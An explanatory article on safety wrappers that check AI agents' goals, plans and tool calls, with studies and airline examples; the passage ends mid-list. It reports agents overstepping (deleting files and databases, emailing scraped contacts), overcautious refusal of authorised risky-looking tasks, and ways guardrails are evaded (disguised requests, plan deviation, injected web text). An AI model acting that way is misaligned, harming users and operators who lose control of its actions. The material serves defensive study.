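# Safety Wrappers for AI Agents: Checking Goals and Plans Before Tools Run

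## What a safety wrapper around an agent is

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by choosing and calling tools over several steps. The tools are software functions that do things like look up a booking, send an email or move money. A safety wrapper is software around the agent that can stop a goal, a plan or a tool call before it takes effect. Some wrappers enforce an operator's written rules, such as the conditions under which an airline cancels a ticket. Others keep the agent to the tasks its operator has assigned and treat everything else as out of scope, whether or not it is harmful. Developers also call these wrappers guardrails, monitors, policy engines or execution gates, and systems with the same name can inspect different things.

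### From a goal to a tool call

The language model inside an agent cannot act on the world directly. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model outputs a tool call, a request to run a named function with given arguments, and other code runs the function and returns the result. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same exchange: the application sends the model a prompt with a list of tools, receives a tool call, executes the code, sends back the output, and then receives either a final answer or more calls. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, a policy engine from Google, call the program that runs this loop the harness. The record of an agent's actions and their results during one task is its trajectory.

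Because a separate program always stands between the request and its effect, there is a natural place to put a check.

Many agents choose one tool call at a time. Others write a plan first. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, defines a plan as a finite sequence π = (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ) of actions, each drawn from the agent's set of tools. Practical plans often need branches, since the right next step depends on what a lookup returns. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) therefore represents a plan as a directed graph whose edges are tool calls with conditions attached. A wrapper can check a plan before it runs only if the agent commits to one that a program or another model can read.

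All this machinery would be excessive for a chatbot. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) points out that an operator can filter a harmful sentence and a reader can ignore it, whereas a forbidden tool call may do irreversible damage as soon as it runs. Tiffany and colleagues list agents that have emptied users' inboxes, deleted production databases and attacked external infrastructure. Harm can also occur without an attacker. One web-browsing agent got a "not found" result, then scraped the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports an allegation that the coding agent Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, which would leave a person watching the screen little time to react.

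### The wrapper's control flow

A wrapper with every checkpoint in place works through seven steps.

1. Receive the goal. The user's request reaches the wrapper before the agent starts work.
2. Gate the goal. The goal gate compares the request with the tasks that the operator has assigned. If the request is out of scope, the wrapper refuses it and no planning takes place.
3. Let the agent plan.
4. Check the plan, if the wrapper has this optional stage. The plan check examines the whole plan before its first tool call and can send it back for repair.
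5. Check each action. The action check examines one proposed tool call, with its actual arguments, just before it runs.
6. Run the call if it passes, and add the result to the trajectory.
7. Return any refusal to the agent with the reason, so that it can propose something else. The loop then resumes at step 5, or at step 3 if the agent needs a new plan.

Real systems merge or drop some of these stages. *AnovaX* (2026) describes a voice assistant in which a single function performs the first two checks. It runs on every plan, rejects any plan that uses a tool outside a list of eleven, and searches both the user's words and the plan's text arguments for about thirty forbidden patterns, such as commands that wipe a disk. One match rejects the whole plan, and the user hears a one-line refusal. *KAIJU* (2026) enforces scope in three places. The planner receives only the tools in scope, the scheduler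 rejects any other tool name, and an execution gate limits how much impact even a permitted tool may have, so that a command-line tool can run diagnostics but nothing destructive. The current version of NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit inspects the user's message before the model receives it and later validates the inputs and outputs of tools. The request flow in NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* includes no separate check on a whole plan.

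Designers also disagree about step 7. Tiffany and colleagues send denials to the agent because escalating each one would shift the burden of enforcement onto the user. This lets the agent correct a mistake, but it also gives an agent controlled by an attacker another attempt.

A wrapper also needs a rule for when a check errs, times out or runs out of retries. A check that fails closed blocks the item in these cases, while one that fails open lets it through. One system can do both. In the experiments of He and colleagues, the planner gets eight retries to produce a plan that passes. After that, the system goes ahead with the best partly verified plan and relies on the action check to block any remaining violations.

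### An airline example

He et al. use a small example to show how the three checks differ. A customer tells an airline's agent, "Cancel reservation RES123." Among other rules, the airline's policy requires the agent to confirm that no flight on the reservation has been flown, and allows it to cancel only within 24 hours of booking. The agent has tools for looking up a reservation, checking flown status, computing the time since booking, and cancelling.

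This request passes the goal gate because cancellations are the agent's job. If the customer had instead asked the agent to rewrite a CV, the goal gate could have rejected the request before the agent planned anything. The request would be harmless, but the airline did not deploy the agent for it.

The plan check deals with a subtler mistake. In the example, the agent plans to look up RES123, compute the hours since booking, cancel if there have been 24 or fewer, and otherwise decline. This plan obeys the second rule but never checks whether the customer has flown, so someone who booked in the morning and flew at noon could cancel a used ticket that evening. To catch the omission, He and colleagues use an automated program verifier, which tests the plan against a formal version of each rule before any tool runs.

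Now suppose the agent repairs its plan but then departs from it. It confirms that nobody has flown on RES123, then issues a cancellation call for RES132. The plan check passed the plan because it was sound. The action check reads the call's actual argument, finds no earlier flown-status check for RES132 in the trajectory, and blocks the call.

The action check would also have stopped the faulty plan, but only at the moment of cancellation, because the trajectory would contain no flown-status check. The plan check catches the fault earlier. In this short task, the agent would have run only two harmless lookups before the action check blocked it. In a longer task, it might already have bought the customer a replacement ticket, and He and colleagues argue that blocking late can leave an agent in a state it cannot recover from.

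Some errors pass all three checks. If the customer typed RES123 but meant another booking, the cancellation matches the request, so a wrapper that enforces the request will allow it. Tiffany and colleagues do not design their system to catch such mistakes and leave them to a separate confirmation step, usually a prompt asking a person for approval. Errors can also get through when the airline omits a rule because, as *Agenra* (2026) notes, a monitor cannot enforce a rule that is missing from its policy.

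### Origins in computer security

The idea is much older than language models. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but existing defences mainly protected against outsiders. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) describes a panel's work on a harder case, a malicious user who already has legitimate access and can run programs. The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do.

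Anderson attached three conditions. The mechanism must be tamperproof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. These conditions were hard to meet even then. The report faulted GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, for suspending its memory checks during privileged operations and for its size, which was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions with supporting software.

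Like that malicious user, an agent has legitimate access, and nobody can fully predict what it will do with it. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, therefore treats the model as an untrusted code generator whose output must be validated before it runs. However, the older policies can't be applied to agents unchanged. A conventional program has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permitted actions in advance. Tiffany and colleagues observe that when a general-purpose assistant makes a call to send money, the call is right if the user asked it to send a refund but theft if the user asked for a summary of the inbox.

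*NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) introduced programmable checks for language models. Its toolkit acted as a proxy between the user and the model. Developers wrote rules in a small language called Colang, mostly to steer conversations, for example to keep a customer-service bot away from politics. They could also attach their own checking functions. The rules sat outside the model, so developers could change them without retraining it and use them with models from several suppliers.

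The toolkit ran its moderation checks by prompting a language model, an arrangement now known as an LLM judge. Such a judge can assess things that no simple rule captures, but it is hard to reconcile with Anderson's third condition, since nobody can test a large language model exhaustively. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) adds that a model used as a monitor still receives text that the agent controls.

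### Refusal training, sandboxes and later review

Developers already train models to refuse harmful requests, but this is not enough, partly because a model sometimes refuses in words and still makes the harmful tool call. Cartagena and Teixeira gave six leading models of early 2026 access to mock tools in regulated fields such as pharmaceuticals and finance. All six sometimes made a forbidden call and then refused the request in their final message, too late to prevent the call. Even with safety instructions in the prompt, 219 such cases remained, a small share of the benchmark's 17,420 runs.

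Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured the gap differently, by taking harmful requests that a model had refused in plain chat and posing a matching version with tools available. The five open models they tested made an unsafe tool call in 10 to 52 percent of these cases. The lowest figure makes Command R 7B look safer than it is, because it called a tool on only 11 percent of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The versions with tools also named specific tools, so the wording may explain part of the gap.

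Better training may narrow this gap. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports a pilot in which the effects of fine-tuning on 80 harmful requests with written refusals, plus 80 benign examples, carried over to tool calls for some models. Two other models stopped calling tools on benign requests after the same training. A stronger argument for a wrapper is that it does not depend on the model's cooperation. A rule in the prompt reaches the model in the same stream of text as the untrusted material it should control, and *Ring-0 by Default* concludes that the monitor has to sit outside the model. Blocking forbidden calls also doesn't seem to deter models from attempting them. In Cartagena and Teixeira's experiments, models attempted these calls about as often with enforcement on as with it off. Rebedea and colleagues recommend using training and external checks together.

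A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and processes a program can reach. It does little for the airline, because the agent needs access to the reservation system to do its job and can use that access to cancel a booking wrongly. But a sandbox can restrict operations that a wrapper around tool calls misses. *Kairos* (2026) points out that a monitor at the tool-call layer observes only the actions an agent declares, and a declared action such as "run this script" can leave out much of what the script does. Anderson's second condition applies here too. *AgentBouncer* (2026) instead checks the individual requests a tool makes to the operating system while it runs, so it can block one harmful operation and let harmless ones proceed.

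Reviewing logs after the fact can show the airline that its agent cancelled a used ticket and help it write a better rule, but the refund may already have gone out. *Kairos* proposes a compromise: the agent works in a staging area, and the monitor holds the effects until it has validated them. This adds less overhead than blocking each proposal until it is checked, if violations are rare.

### Counting a wrapper's errors

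Any check makes two kinds of mistake. Suppose an action check examines 1,000 proposed cancellations, 50 of which break a rule (these counts are invented).

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe calls | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Acceptable calls | 19 | 931 | 950 |

The false negative rate is the share of unsafe items that the check lets through, here 5 out of 50, or 10 percent. Recall is one minus this rate, or 90 percent. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable items that the check blocks, here 19 out of 950, or 2 percent. Both rates are needed to judge a check, since one that blocks everything has perfect recall but also blocks every acceptable item.

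The share of requests that are harmful also affects what proportion of blocks are mistaken. Rebedea and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo on equal numbers of harmful and helpful requests. The model alone blocked 93 percent of the harmful requests. With their moderation checks added, it blocked close to 99 percent of the harmful requests and 2 percent of the helpful ones. If only one request in a thousand were harmful, the same rates applied to 100,000 requests would produce about 99 correct blocks and 2,000 mistaken ones.

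The risk of a wrongful block also grows with each call. If a wrapper wrongly blocks 2 percent of acceptable calls and its errors are independent, an agent that needs 20 acceptable calls has about a one-in-three chance of being wrongly blocked at least once. For this reason, Dantas and colleagues judge enforcement mainly by the safe success rate, the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly without breaking any rule.

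## Blocking goals that are out of scope

The goal gate, the wrapper's first check, must enforce a scope that differs between deployments, whereas refusal training mostly covers harms that matter to every operator. For example, an airline and a law firm can build agents on the same model, but each will want its agent to refuse most of the tasks the other's agent accepts.

### Scope and harm

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma et al., 2025) uses the term "operational safety" for a model's ability to accept requests within its assigned purpose and refuse those outside it. It argues that an agent that answers a forbidden but harmless question has lost control. That seems too strong for an airline bot that writes a limerick, but off-topic answers can still cause problems for the operator. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) points out that a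 chatbot that strays off topic may give medical or legal advice.

The airline's agent could receive any of these (invented) requests:

| | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless** | "Cancel my reservation RES123." Let the agent plan. | "Rewrite my CV." Refuse, and tell the user what the agent can do. |
| **Harmful** | "Cancel my ex-husband's flight so that he misses the hearing." Refuse, because the user has no authority over the booking. | "Write a program that steals passwords." Refuse, and don't suggest a rewording. |

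Testing only for scope would let through the request about the ex-husband, since cancelling flights is the agent's job, and testing only for harm would let through the CV request, which is harmless but out of scope.

Some requests don't fit any cell until the user says more. "Sort out my trip to Madrid" could mean cancelling a flight, moving it or planning some sightseeing. The wrapper should ask which the user means, then judge the answer together with the original request. The operator should not count on the agent to ask. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 263 pairs of tasks in which one changed detail decides whether the agent should act or hold back. Refusing and asking for clarification both count as holding back. Where the detail made the requested action ambiguous, none of the 17 models tested handled both versions correctly in more than about 53 percent of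 pairs.

### Four ways to test a request

Every method needs a description of the scope. In *MAS-Guard* (2026), the operator lists which features are in scope and which are out, with no feature on both lists, and describes accepted or prohibited topics in ordinary language. The topic policy can be an allowlist, a denylist or both. This choice matters most for requests that nobody foresaw, which an allowlist refuses and a denylist lets through. An operator such as an airline can't list everything it doesn't do, so an allowlist is safer for an agent with powerful tools.

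The table below gives the input and output of four common methods, with an invented request that each is liable to get wrong.

| Method | Input | Output | A likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of permitted task types | The request and the list | One task type, or "none of these" | Files "Cancel my hotel room" under flight cancellations |
| Keyword denylist | The request and a list of words | Match or no match | Blocks "What is my fare code?" because "code" is on the list |
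| Trained classifier | The written scope and the request | A score from 0 to 1, which the gate compares with a threshold | Rejects "And the other one too", which names no topic |
| LLM judge | The written scope and the request, in a prompt | A verdict, often with a reason | Accepts a maths puzzle that the user presents as part of a refund calculation |

Keyword lists take little compute and behave predictably, but they also match requests that mention a blocked topic only in passing. *Carolina Guide* (2026), which describes an assistant for questions about academic policy, reports that strict guardrails often refuse valid questions containing out-of-scope trigger terms. After a refusal, the assistant searches the policy documents for related material and offers the user a permitted wording. The developers have not yet tested with users whether these suggestions help.

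The other methods differ mainly in speed and in how easily an operator can change the scope. Chua and colleagues trained classifiers that need about 0.03 seconds per request on a modest graphics processor. These classifiers take the scope as an input, so a new scope requires no retraining. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) compared retrieval of similar examples, a prompted language model, a hybrid of the two and a fine-tuned classifier. It chose the prompted model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, as the best balance of speed, simple deployment and performance across different agents.

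### How well gates recognise out-of-scope requests

Builders of voice assistants and customer-service bots faced this problem before language-model agents existed. Their systems sorted each message into one of a fixed set of intents, such as transferring money, but few public datasets included messages that matched no intent. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset of 22,500 in-scope queries covering 150 intents, plus 1,200 out-of-scope queries in the same style. Some out-of-scope queries were close to in-scope ones, such as a request to create a contact for "mom" when texting her was in scope.

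Larson and colleagues tried three ways to detect out-of-scope queries: training the classifier with an extra "out of scope" class, rejecting queries on which the classifier had low confidence, and running a separate in-or-out classifier first. BERT, a language model they fine-tuned for the task, assigned about 96 percent of in-scope queries to the right intent but caught at most 59 percent of out-of-scope ones. Rasa, a chatbot toolkit, caught the most out-of-scope queries, 66 percent, but was less accurate than BERT on in-scope ones. A classifier can therefore sort permitted requests very accurately and still miss many of the requests it should block.

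Later systems added large language models. In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) used a small classifier for clear cases and sent uncertain ones to Llama 3.1 8B, which chose among the three most likely intents or declared the message out of scope. They tested the system on 6,492 real messages from a deployed dialogue system. When they sent every message to the language model, fine-tuning it raised out-of-scope recall from 0.40 to 0.70. Precision stayed at about 0.51, meaning that nearly half of the messages it rejected were actually in scope.

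Out-of-scope goals seem easier to detect when an agent has a narrower remit. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) reports that language models detected out-of-scope messages better when the researchers shortened the list of permitted intents. Older BERT-based classifiers were still the best at detecting these messages, but they were the worst at sorting in-scope ones.

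Chua and colleagues report much higher scores, but on synthetic data. They wanted a gate that was ready before launch, when there are no user messages to train on, so they had GPT-4o write pairs of scopes and requests. On held-out pairs, one of their two classifiers had precision and recall of 0.99, while a simple threshold on text similarity had recall of only 0.42. On three outside collections of harmful prompts, with each prompt paired with a randomly chosen scope, the same classifier's recall fell to between 0.74 and 0.83. The other classifier, which had scored slightly lower on the synthetic pairs, had recall of 0.86 to 0.99. Choosing a gate by its scores on synthetic requests can therefore mean choosing the worse one.

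The tests also used prompts from JailbreakBench, some of which are benign. A benign prompt about cooking is still out of scope for a tax assistant, so blocking it may be correct even though a test of harm would count the block as an error. The precision figures of 0.76 and 0.82 are therefore hard to interpret.

Out-of-scope requests are harder to block when they are disguised. Lei et al. gave each model 21 written scopes, one at a time, such as a bank helper's. Under each scope, they asked the model in-scope questions, exam questions on unrelated subjects, and the same exam questions after another model had rewritten them to resemble in-scope requests. The percentages below are for English.

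| Model | In-scope requests accepted | Plain out-of-scope requests refused | Disguised out-of-scope requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9 | 7.9 | 78.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and each had to enforce its own scope while answering rather than judge requests in a separate gate. The results still show that the choice of model matters a lot, and that a model can look adequate on plain requests but fail almost completely on disguised ones. Prompting can close much of the gap. When Lei and colleagues added an instruction after the user's text telling the model to forget that text and focus on the system prompt, Llama's refusals of disguised requests rose from 4 to 85 percent, and it still accepted nearly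 as many in-scope requests. But a similar instruction cut Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's acceptance of in-scope requests from 97 to 57 percent, so operators have to test such a fix on the model they will use.

One of their experiments supports keeping the gate separate from the conversation. After Llama, acting as a human-resources helper, had accepted a single disguised request, it refused only 53 percent of plain out-of-scope requests, down from 99.6 percent. A gate that judges each message on its own would avoid this problem, but it could not interpret a message like "And the other one too". Giving the gate the user's earlier requests, without the agent's replies, might be a workable compromise.

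Tests for harm have a related weakness, because a model may react to how risky a request looks. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of each task, which use the same tools and workflow but differ in whether the task looks risky and whether the agent has permission to do it. GPT-5.5 behaved safely on 99.5 percent of the tasks that looked routine but were unauthorised, and completed only 28.7 percent of those that looked risky but were authorised. Kimi K3 was equally safe on the first group and completed 58.7 percent of the second, so GPT-5.5's greater caution did not make it safer on the first. An operator whose ordinary work looks alarming, such as a fraud department, should therefore test its gate on legitimate requests that look risky.

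### Gates that run in parallel with the agent

A gate that calls a language model adds a delay, which developers can hide by starting the agent at the same time. The agent may then act before the gate has finished checking the goal. Suppose the check takes 900 milliseconds, and the agent issues its first tool call, to cancel an airline ticket, after 600. If the call takes another 100, the ticket is cancelled at 700 milliseconds. Blocking the goal at 900 stops the agent but doesn't restore the booking.

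In the OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, input guardrails start alongside the model and its tool calls by default. The model may therefore already have run tools when a guardrail triggers, according to OpenAI's *Guardrails*. Setting `runInParallel` to false makes the guardrail finish first. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends this blocking mode when starting the agent would be too costly or risky, and the parallel mode when speed matters more than wasted work. An agent that can cancel tickets needs the blocking mode, or some other way to hold its first tool call until the guardrail finishes.

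Blocking does not cover every tool call. Input guardrails in the SDK run only for the first agent in a chain, so if a support agent hands a task to a refunds agent, no input guardrail checks the second agent's goal. OpenAI advises developers who need to check every custom tool call to put the check next to the tool that has the side effect. These tool guardrails run on every call to a developer-defined function, but not on calls to the SDK's built-in shell and computer-use tools.

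A small coding error can also make a gate block the wrong requests. Both OpenAI pages include a sample gate meant to stop a customer-support agent from doing maths homework. In *Guardrails and human review*, the gate triggers when the checking model classifies a request as homework. In *Guardrails*, the input gate triggers when the model classifies it as not homework, so as written it lets homework through and blocks support questions. A developer would find this mistake quickly by trying one request of each kind.

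The correct version can fail open, because if the checking model returns no result, the comparison in the code comes out false and the request goes through. For cybersecurity work, the same guide tells developers to fail closed when a review of a sensitive action times out. OpenAI also offers a library of ready-made guardrails with a setting that raises an exception when a guardrail fails to run. The developer's code can then treat the exception as a refusal.

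### Limiting the tools after accepting a goal

Once the gate has accepted a goal, the wrapper can use it to reduce what the agent is able to do. A customer who wants a different seat needs the agent to look up a booking and change a seat, but not to cancel anything. *KAIJU*, the system that enforces scope at the planner, the scheduler and the execution gate, provides a mechanism for this. Its execution gate permits a tool call only if all three of these conditions hold:

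- t ∈ S
- I(t, p) ≤ min(σ, c)
- C(t, p, u) = allow

The first condition requires the tool t to be in the scope S, the list of tools that the operator's policy permits. The second limits I, the impact of calling the tool with arguments p, which is normally 0 for reading, 1 for writing and 2 for deleting. The impact must not exceed the lower of σ, the ceiling that the program or person starting the task sets for the whole task, and c, the policy's cap for that tool. The third requires an external service to confirm that user u may make this call. If the service doesn't answer, the gate blocks the call.

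Suppose the airline rates the impact of a lookup at 0, a seat change at 1 and a cancellation at 2, and caps the cancellation tool at 2. The customer opens the seat-change form on the website, which sets σ to 1. If the agent tries to cancel the booking, the lower ceiling is min(1, 2) = 1. The cancellation's impact of 2 exceeds this ceiling, so the gate blocks the call without consulting the external service. If the customer had opened the cancellation form, σ would be 2, the lower ceiling would be min(2, 2) = 2, and the call would go on to the clearance check. For a command-line tool with a cap of 1, the lower ceiling is min(2, 1) = 1 even with σ at 2, so the gate blocks a command with impact 2.

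In this example, the website sets σ from the form the customer opened. An LLM judge could instead infer σ from free text, but then a misreading of the request would raise the ceiling. *KAIJU* rules this out by requiring σ to come from outside the model's control. The airline could also give each form its own scope, so the planner for a seat change never receives the cancellation tool. It would have to keep those scopes separate, because *KAIJU* combines scopes by pooling their tools, although it keeps the lower cap for each tool.

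The rule would miss the earlier mix-up between RES123 and RES132 if both bookings belonged to the customer. Cancelling the wrong one would satisfy every condition, because the clearance service receives the tool, the arguments and the user's identity but not the request. *ScopeJudge* (2026) offers evidence that this omission matters. It tested how well eight LLM judges spotted out-of-scope tool calls by agents that probe computer systems for weaknesses. The judges' median recall was 0.005 when they received only a fixed policy, and it rose sharply when they also received the user's request. The goal gate should therefore pass the request to the later checks along with its verdict.

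Unlike systems that explain a refusal to the agent, *KAIJU* also tells its planner only that a step failed, which makes it harder for a hijacked model to work out the limits. However, any failed step triggers a repair routine that may try different arguments or another tool, so the system can still search for a way round a block while treating it as an ordinary failure. It has no option to ask the user. Its published tests measure speed and task completion, not how many unsafe calls the gate would catch. The gate is probably weakest on the command line, where it estimates a command's impact by matching patterns in it.

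### Acceptable goals and unacceptable means

The main objection to goal gates is that an agent can pursue an acceptable goal by unacceptable means. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the goal is to cancel the outbound flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Any airline's gate should accept this goal, but some models cancelled first, then found no suitable seat and left the traveller without a flight.

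Their benchmark also gives a rough idea of how much a gate could miss. In 63 percent of the pairs, the reason not to act was visible in the request or the list of tools. In the other 37 percent, it appeared only after the agent had started using tools, so even a gate that judged every request perfectly would have missed it. These shares reflect how the researchers balanced their categories and may be quite different in real traffic.

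A conversation can also drift from the goal the gate accepted. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri et al., 2026) describes a user who asks for a summary of an internal sales report, then for individual customers' records, and then for the agent to send them outside the company. Its preliminary results cover 13 models in simulated conversations averaging 14.7 turns. The unsafe completion rate was 2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 58 percent for Mistral Large 3, and their over-refusal rates were 7 and 33 percent. Running the goal gate on every user message would catch some of this drift, but it would not help when the permission for an unchanged request expires.

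Defenders of goal gates can reply that the plan check and the action check exist for these cases. A plan check could require the agent to find a replacement seat before it cancels, and an action check can read the destination address before the agent sends customer records. In a partial test of this reply, Yang and colleagues added GuardAgent, which writes a small program to check tool calls, to four models. Safety on the routine-looking unauthorised tasks improved for all four, for example from 91.2 to 98.9 percent with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Completion of risky-looking authorised tasks barely changed for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but it fell from 28.7 to 18.2 percent for GPT-5.5 and from 38.5 to 26.8 percent for Nemotron Nano, a smaller model.

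Later checks can catch bad methods, though they sometimes block a lot of legitimate work too. They can't replace the goal gate, because some out-of-scope requests never involve a tool. The airline's agent can rewrite a CV without making a tool call, so an action check would have nothing to inspect.

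## Checking a plan before the first tool runs

An agent can turn an acceptable goal into a bad plan, so the wrapper checks the plan before any tool runs.

### What a checkable plan contains

Suppose a company's agent receives the goal "Email Dana the number of customers who joined in May." It might write this (invented) plan:

1. `customers = read_customers(joined="May")`
2. `total = count(customers)`
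3. `send_email(to="Dana", body=total)`

Each step names a tool and its arguments, and the numbering fixes the order. Some arguments are fixed values, such as "May". Others refer to the result of an earlier step, so a checker can trace data from one call to the next before the data exist. Checking only the tools and their order would miss a change from `body=total` to `body=customers`, which would send Dana the whole list.

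*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a reference design for systems of agents, also has each step declare its expected side effects and has the plan include rules for recovery and stopping. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a small planning language with six kinds of step: retrieve a stored result, call a tool, process text with an isolated model, show output to the user, branch, and loop. The language forbids calculations inside arguments, so a checker can find every dependency by reading the plan.

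Agents that choose one tool call at a time, a design called ReAct (short for "reason and act"), don't produce a full plan before the first tool runs. When such an agent asks to read the customer list, a checker can't inspect a later step, such as emailing the list, because the agent hasn't chosen it yet.

Asking a ReAct agent to write a plan first only partly solves the problem, because the agent may not follow it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested whether three models carried out their declared steps in order. The models did so in 12 to 45 percent of runs on three benchmarks, and in 42 to 68 percent on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites. They followed longer plans less often. On WebArena, Qwen3.6 followed 59 percent of plans with four or five steps, but only 5 percent of plans with more than ten. The test also allowed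 extra actions between the declared steps, so a run that counted as following the plan could still include tool calls that a check of the plan would have missed.

### A filter made of rules

*AnovaX*, the voice assistant with eleven permitted tools and about thirty forbidden patterns, uses a simple plan check. Google's Gemini model writes the plan as a list of steps, each with a tool name and parameters. A filter then checks the plan against both lists and rejects any plan with more than eight steps or a wait of more than five seconds. Filtering a plan and handing it over for execution takes less than 0.05 seconds, compared with 0.7 to 2 seconds for writing it, so there is little reason to make the check optional.

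One permitted tool, `plan_subtask`, passes part of the goal back to Gemini, which writes a sub-plan. The same filter checks every sub-plan, and nesting stops at two levels. If an essential step fails, Gemini can propose new batches of actions for up to six turns, and the filter checks each batch too. Without these repeat checks, a forbidden step could enter through a sub-plan or a recovery attempt. However, the filter never checks the whole course of action at once, because it examines each piece separately and a sub-plan may not exist until earlier steps have run.

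The filter would reject a harmless plan to search the web for "best password manager", because "password" is a forbidden pattern. It would probably pass a much worse plan that sends the user's boss a resignation letter when the user only asked for a draft. The plan opens the mail program, types the letter and presses the keys that send it. Every tool is on the list, the plan is short, and its wording contains none of the forbidden patterns that *AnovaX* gives as examples.

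*AnovaX* acknowledges that its filter does nothing about harmful uses of permitted tools, such as opening a phishing page. Its published table of tests includes only one forbidden request, to delete the downloads folder, which the assistant refused. One request is far too few to estimate a false negative rate.

### Inspection by a language model

A language model could detect that the user asked only for a draft. An early system of this kind, *TrustAgent* (Hua, Yang and colleagues, 2024), works in four steps and is built around written safety regulations for housekeeping, finance, medicine, food and chemistry.

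1. Retrieve. A search model finds the five regulations most relevant to the user's instructions and the steps so far. The agent receives them while planning.
2. Inspect. GPT-4, acting as a safety inspector, decides whether each regulation applies to the proposed action and whether the action breaks it.
3. Criticise. The inspector names the broken regulation and explains the problem. In one of the paper's examples, an order to sell five bitcoins at a price of zero breaks a regulation about selling property at a reasonable price.
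4. Revise. The agent proposes something else. If it keeps making the same mistake, the system halts.

Hua and colleagues call this "post-planning" inspection, but the inspector examines one proposed action at a time, together with the steps before it, so it is closer to an action check than to a check on a finished plan.

The system was tested on 70 tasks. GPT-4 simulated the tools and scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. The scores below are averages across the five fields.

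| Agent's model | Safety without TrustAgent | Safety with it | Helpfulness without it | Helpfulness with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.15 | 2.56 | 1.51 | 1.59 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.22 | 2.02 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Claude 2 | 1.83 | 2.57 | 0.99 | 1.29 |

The agents also had the regulations in their prompts, so these gains cannot all be attributed to inspection. On the medical tasks, where the researchers tested inspection alone, it raised GPT-3.5's safety score from 0.76 to 2.04 but lowered GPT-4's from 2.65 to 2.40. Giving GPT-4 the regulations without an inspector raised its score to 2.94. The inspector may therefore have helped mainly when it was a stronger model than the agent. GPT-4 also served as simulator, inspector and scorer, so if it missed a danger when inspecting, it could easily miss it again when scoring.

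The models in that study are obsolete, and newer systems have built on its ideas in different ways. Safiron is a model trained specifically to inspect whole plans, while He and colleagues use a program verifier instead of a model. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) keeps the cycle of criticism and revision but generates the feedback with simple rules, such as "Missing required parameter user_id".

Checks before execution are now common in research. Of the 38 studies Dantas and colleagues reviewed, 15 use them and 8 use checks at run time. But most of the 15 require a finite workflow that someone has specified in advance, which doesn't exist when an agent makes a new plan for each request.

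### One tool per step

In a plan-then-execute design, a planner writes the whole plan and a separate executor carries it out. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends that the planner name one tool for each step and that the executor receive only that tool during that step. In the paper's example, the agent calculates a cost and then emails the result. During the calculation, the executor has a calculator but no email tool, so instructions planted in the figures cannot make it send a message.

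This limits the tools but not the arguments. If a language model fills in the arguments at the email step, it can still email the wrong person. Girrens and Wang instead use a deterministic interpreter, which takes the arguments from the plan and cannot add, remove or reorder steps. A fixed plan can still carry bad data. Del Rosario and colleagues describe a plan to find a company report online and email a summary to the chief executive. If an attacker controls the website, the agent will follow its plan and deliver the attacker's text.

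Some goals don't allow a fixed plan. Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, give the example of finding an email from the boss and doing whatever it says. The agent can't list the steps before reading the email. Tasks that only need a model to interpret text, such as summarising reviews, can still follow a fixed plan because the model doesn't choose any actions. They cite an earlier analysis that found no WebArena tasks whose steps had to come from the data, though real users' requests may well be vaguer than benchmark tasks.

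Baya, an AI agent, turns each request into a Python program before it visits the live website. It completed 77.8 percent of 581 WebArena tasks, compared with 66.7 percent for a ReAct agent that could also use the websites' programming interfaces. Planning ahead therefore need not make an agent less capable. It did make Baya slower, at 327 seconds per task instead of 87, and its developers had to build a documented interface for each website by hand.

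### The argument for checking the whole plan

The case for a plan check rests on four premises.

1. Harmless steps can add up to a harmful plan. Reading the customer list is routine and so is sending an email, but together they can leak the list. A check that judges each call in isolation would pass both.
2. The plan reveals the combination before any step runs. This is true when the plan contains `body=customers`. It is false when the harm depends on a value that appears only at run time. If the agent looks up Dana's address and the directory returns a different Dana at another company, the plan looks exactly the same.
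3. The checker can distinguish harmful combinations from harmless ones. Many legitimate tasks involve reading customer records and then sending an email, so a rule against that sequence of tools would block a lot of ordinary work.
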